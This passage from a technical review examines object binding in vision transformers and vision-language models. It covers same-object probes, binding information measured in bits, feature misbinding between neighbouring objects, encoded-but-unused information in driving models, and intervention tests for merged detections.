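For merged detections, the more important result is how well the probe tells different objects apart. It recognised two objects as different less often when they were of the same class than when they were of different classes, by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 points in DINOv3. The gap remained when Singal compared pairs at equal distances (12.6 points) or of equal size (13.1 points).

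As a baseline, Singal measured the similarity between two tokens by the angle between them. This baseline had a same-class gap of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, so the larger gap doesn't come only from objects of one class having similar tokens. The signal that links patches of the same object also partly links different objects of the same class.

The gap on COCO was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 points for objects covering fewer than 24 patches, which include many distant pedestrians. The pairs were not necessarily neighbours, so these figures don't give the error rate for two people standing side by side. To measure that, a tester would need to run the probe on patches from either side of the border between them and compare the result with equally close patches from a person and a parked car.

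### Measuring binding in bits

The same-object probe tests whether patches belong together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, instead measure whether a network's vectors identify the right combinations of features. They define binding information as

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

O is the list of objects present, and Z is the internal vector or set of vectors. H(O) is the uncertainty about the list when Z is unknown, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

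In the opening example, suppose the two scenes are equally likely, so H(O) is 1 bit. The result then depends on what the vectors preserve:

| What the vectors allow | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty left | Binding information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distinction, because they are added together | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 90% certainty about the right scene | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Complete certainty | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

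The value in the middle row is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47. So a probe can be right 90% of the time while recovering only about half of the information.

Huang and colleagues applied the measure to DINOv2-Large with artificial images. Each image contained 18 objects without overlap, made from six colours and six shapes, and the full set had eight of each. They trained probes to read which colours and shapes were present, and separate probes to read which of the 64 combinations were present. The accuracies below follow from the published error reductions:

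| Source | Colours and shapes | Combinations | Binding information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 97.8% | 90.0% | 19.4 of 39.9 bits (48.5%) |
| All patch tokens | 97.9% | 99.1% | 36.8 of 39.9 bits (92.2%) |

The summary token contains almost as much information about individual colours and shapes as the patch tokens, but less than half of the binding information. This is another form of the loss through pooling, and testing only for which features were present would have missed it.

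These percentages are lower limits, because a better probe might recover more. On the summary token, a linear probe recovered only 14.3% of the binding information, while one that multiplied pairs of values recovered 44.9%. A large neural network recovered slightly more, the 48.5% in the table.

The experiment doesn't test identical neighbours, because the list O records only whether a combination of features is present. Adding a second red square doesn't change the list. Testing two pedestrians with the same features would require including position in the definition of an object. Huang and colleagues point out that location often distinguishes objects that share all their other features.

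The two methods also give different results for occlusion. Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in artificial 3D scenes so that objects hid more of one another, and the share of binding information in DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Singal found almost no effect of occlusion on the same-object signal when comparing objects of equal size. These results may be compatible, because Huang and colleagues used the summary token and an average of the patch tokens for this test, while Singal compared individual patches. Lowering the camera also changes how objects look, apart from how much of them is hidden.

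### Interference in vision-language models

Some of the clearest examples of features assigned to the wrong object come from vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) examined how one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, represents coloured letters. They showed it single letters in four shapes and four colours, and compared its internal vectors for the 16 combinations.

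If the model stored each combination of colour and shape separately, a red T would be no more similar to a red L than to a blue H. If it stored colour and shape separately from each other, letters that share one feature would be partly similar. The observed similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern for separate features and at 0.63 with the pattern for separate combinations. Storing features separately lets a network represent new combinations, but it also lets objects that share a feature interfere with one another.

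When the model then searched a crowded image for a target letter, such as a green T, its attention went mainly to wrong letters that shared the target's colour or shape. This is consistent with interference, but doesn't prove that the misplaced attention caused wrong answers.

A test on another model, Molmo-7B, provides causal evidence that attention controls which object the model reports. Molmo counts objects by writing each one's coordinates in turn. While it was writing one object's coordinates, the researchers replaced its attention map with the map from a later object. The model then wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. Misdirected attention can therefore make the model omit objects even when the image and patch tokens stay the same. DETR-style detectors also use attention, but their queries work in parallel, so they would not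 skip objects in this way.

Training a model to point to objects one at a time can reduce the interference. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to count up to 10 artificial objects, one answering directly and the other pointing to each object first. On images with 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy dropped to 0% for the larger counts, while the pointing version still counted well. Pointing also helped with larger counts in real photographs, but both versions had difficulty there even with counts they had been trained on.

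### When the answer belongs to a neighbour

In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested seven vision-language models on photographs with groups of three to six objects of one class, such as a row of cars in different colours. They asked, for example, what colour the leftmost car was or where the red one was. They excluded images with severe occlusion or tiny objects. They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the group.

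Five open models misbound features in 19.8% of all answers on average, and two commercial models did so in 7.6%. For both sets of models, about 81% of these errors matched an object directly next to the target. Most groups of objects contain only three, and both of the others are next to the middle one, so the 81% is weaker evidence of interference between neighbours than it would be in larger groups. Given the published group sizes, about 60% of a model's errors would match an adjacent object if it picked one of the other objects at random.

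Questions about an object's neighbour raise the share further. If a model is asked for the colour of the car to the right of the red car and answers "red", the error counts as adjacent misbinding, although the model may only have failed to follow the instruction. The excess over 60% is therefore some evidence of local interference, but it doesn't show how strong that interference is.

Xu and colleagues also cropped the images around the target and reworded the questions to match. This table gives the results for five of the models:

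| Model | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, crop | Misbinding, full image | Misbinding, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 47.9% | 68.1% | 34.3% | 15.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 62.2% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.9% | 66.7% | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 71.5% | 71.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.2% | 71.8% | 8.9% | 10.0% |

Cropping more than halved misbinding in LLaVA and nearly halved it in MiniCPM, as expected if neighbouring objects interfere. It hardly changed the rate in InternVL3 and slightly raised it in the two commercial models.

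The crops remove most of each neighbour, yet 9% to 15% of the answers still match a neighbour's colour. Some crops include part of a neighbour, but some of the matches are probably ordinary colour mistakes. A matching colour therefore doesn't prove that the model took it from the neighbour. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't establish an internal cause.

A model can give one car the colour of a neighbouring car and still count both, so misbinding differs from the detection errors found by testing neighbouring objects. For a merged detection, the model must also fail to separate the two cars. Asking about colours can help a tester find scenes where objects interfere with each other, but the tester still has to check the detection boxes.

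### Information that a model encodes but does not use

A model can also answer wrongly even when its internal vectors contain the right answer. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) distinguished this problem from a failure to encode the information. They used a driving simulator to create images that differed in only one property, such as whether a pedestrian stood ahead or how many there were, and trained linear probes to read that property from each layer of six small models.

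If both the probe and the model do badly, the paper calls this a perceptual failure. If the probe succeeds on the last layer but the model answers wrongly, it calls this a cognitive failure. The table shows examples at a distance of 5 metres:

| Question | Model | Correct answers | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a pedestrian ahead? | InternVL3.5 | 87.0% | 94.8% |
| Is there a traffic barrel ahead? | VST-SFT | 85.0% | 100.0% |
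| How many traffic barrels are ahead? | InternVL3.5 | 74.2% | 96.1% |
| Which of the truck's blinkers is on? | InternVL3.5 | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Ovis2.5 | 50.0% | 64.9% |

InternVL3.5 did no better than guessing on the blinkers, although a probe could read the answer almost perfectly. Better image features would not fix this error, because the information had already reached the last layer. The error on walking direction is closer to a perceptual failure. Chance accuracy for both answers and probes is 50% on the yes/no and two-way questions and 20% on the counts, which ran from zero to four.

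The counting results are the most relevant to merged objects. The probes read the number of barrels correctly in 96% to 98% of cases, but the number of pedestrians in only 82% to 89%. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the pedestrians were harder to count because they could overlap, whereas the barrels always stood in a neat row. The two objects also differ in size and shape, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap. Testing pedestrians alone at different spacings would isolate it.

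The probes detected whether a nearby object was present almost perfectly in the middle and later layers of the vision part, but did worse when the object was 30 to 50 metres away. At 30 metres, a pedestrian measured only 49 by 92 pixels in images 1,920 pixels wide. The probes trained on simulated pedestrians also worked on real photographs from nuScenes, correctly identifying whether a pedestrian was present in 82% to 98% of 168 images.

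The study tested vision-language models, but a similar distinction applies to detectors. If a detector places a box well around a person but scores it as background, a probe on the features inside the box can show whether the evidence for a person was still readable.

### What a probe can't show

A probe shows that a particular decoder can extract information from a layer, not that later layers use it. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

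1. The layer contains some information about it.
2. A given type of decoder can read it accurately.
3. The method has identified the direction in which the network stores it.
4. A reconstruction of the layer can replace the original without changing the network's behaviour.
5. Changing the feature changes the behaviour in the expected way.
6. The explanation predicts the results of new interventions.

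A successful probe supports the first two levels. A claim that poor binding caused a merged detection needs at least the fifth.

A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be in a form the probe can't read. In the single-number example of superposition, a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The driving study therefore uses "not encoded" to mean only that a linear probe can't read the information. Its probes also read averages over many patches, and averaging can remove details that individual patches contain.

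A probe that predicts whether two patches belong to the same object needs a control for distance, because nearby patches often do. The tester can train a second probe that receives only the distance between the patches. If it is as accurate as the first, the tokens added no useful information beyond distance. The tester should evaluate both probes on images that were not used in training and report separate results for nearby patches of the same class.

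None of the studies cited here tests whether a probe's errors predict missed or merged objects in a driving or medical detector. Low binding information, a large same-class gap and a crowded scene may occur together without one causing another.

### From a readable signal to a cause

To show that the network uses a signal, researchers change it and measure what happens to the output. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, the researchers took the part of each patch token that their probe reads and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained the layers that outline objects. The average IoU for individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave every patch of an object the average of that object's values, the IoU rose to 37.0%.

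The changes went in the expected direction, but shuffling may also have damaged other information. The paper states that it doesn't establish a causal link between binding and performance on such tasks. Shuffling an equally large, randomly chosen part of the tokens would help separate the two effects.

Theodoridis and colleagues steered models by adding a probe's direction to their internal vectors or subtracting it. They asked each model to describe an image with a pedestrian, then asked again while shifting the vectors towards "no pedestrian". The pedestrian disappeared from the description in 94% to 100% of valid cases, while the rest of the description stayed accurate. Steering from one pedestrian to two worked in 74% to 98% of cases for five models, but in only 3 of 38 for DriveFusionQA, a model trained further for driving.

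These success rates are generous because Theodoridis and colleagues tried several strengths and counted a success if any worked. The test still shows that changing the vectors can remove a visible pedestrian from a model's output, but not that neighbours cause such a change in ordinary images.

For a detector, a tester could combine probes with the images from a spacing sweep:

1. Select targets that have their own box when alone but lose it beside a neighbour. Include targets at the same spacing that keep their box.
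2. Train a same-object probe on other images, using the layer that the detector's later stages read. Check whether it confuses the two people more often when the detector misses or merges them.
3. Take the image with the neighbour and replace the target's patch tokens with those from the image without the neighbour. Run the remaining stages and check whether the target's box returns.
4. Repeat the replacement with only the part of the tokens that the probe reads, then with a random part of the same size.
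5. Reverse the test by copying tokens from the image with the neighbour into the image without it. If the copied tokens are responsible, the target's box should disappear.

The replacement in step 3 works best when the neighbour stands behind or beside the target, because the target's pixels are then the same in both images. The tester should also copy the same number of background tokens, since any mismatch between copied and original tokens could disturb the detector.

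Suppose 100 targets lose their box beside a neighbour. Replacing all of the target's tokens recovers 70, replacing only the part that the probe reads recovers 40, and replacing a random part recovers 5. The signal that the probe reads would account for about 35 of the losses, and other information in the target's tokens would account for about 30 more. The 30 targets that stay missing even with all their tokens replaced suggest that the cause is in the neighbour's own tokens, mixing in later layers, or duplicate removal.
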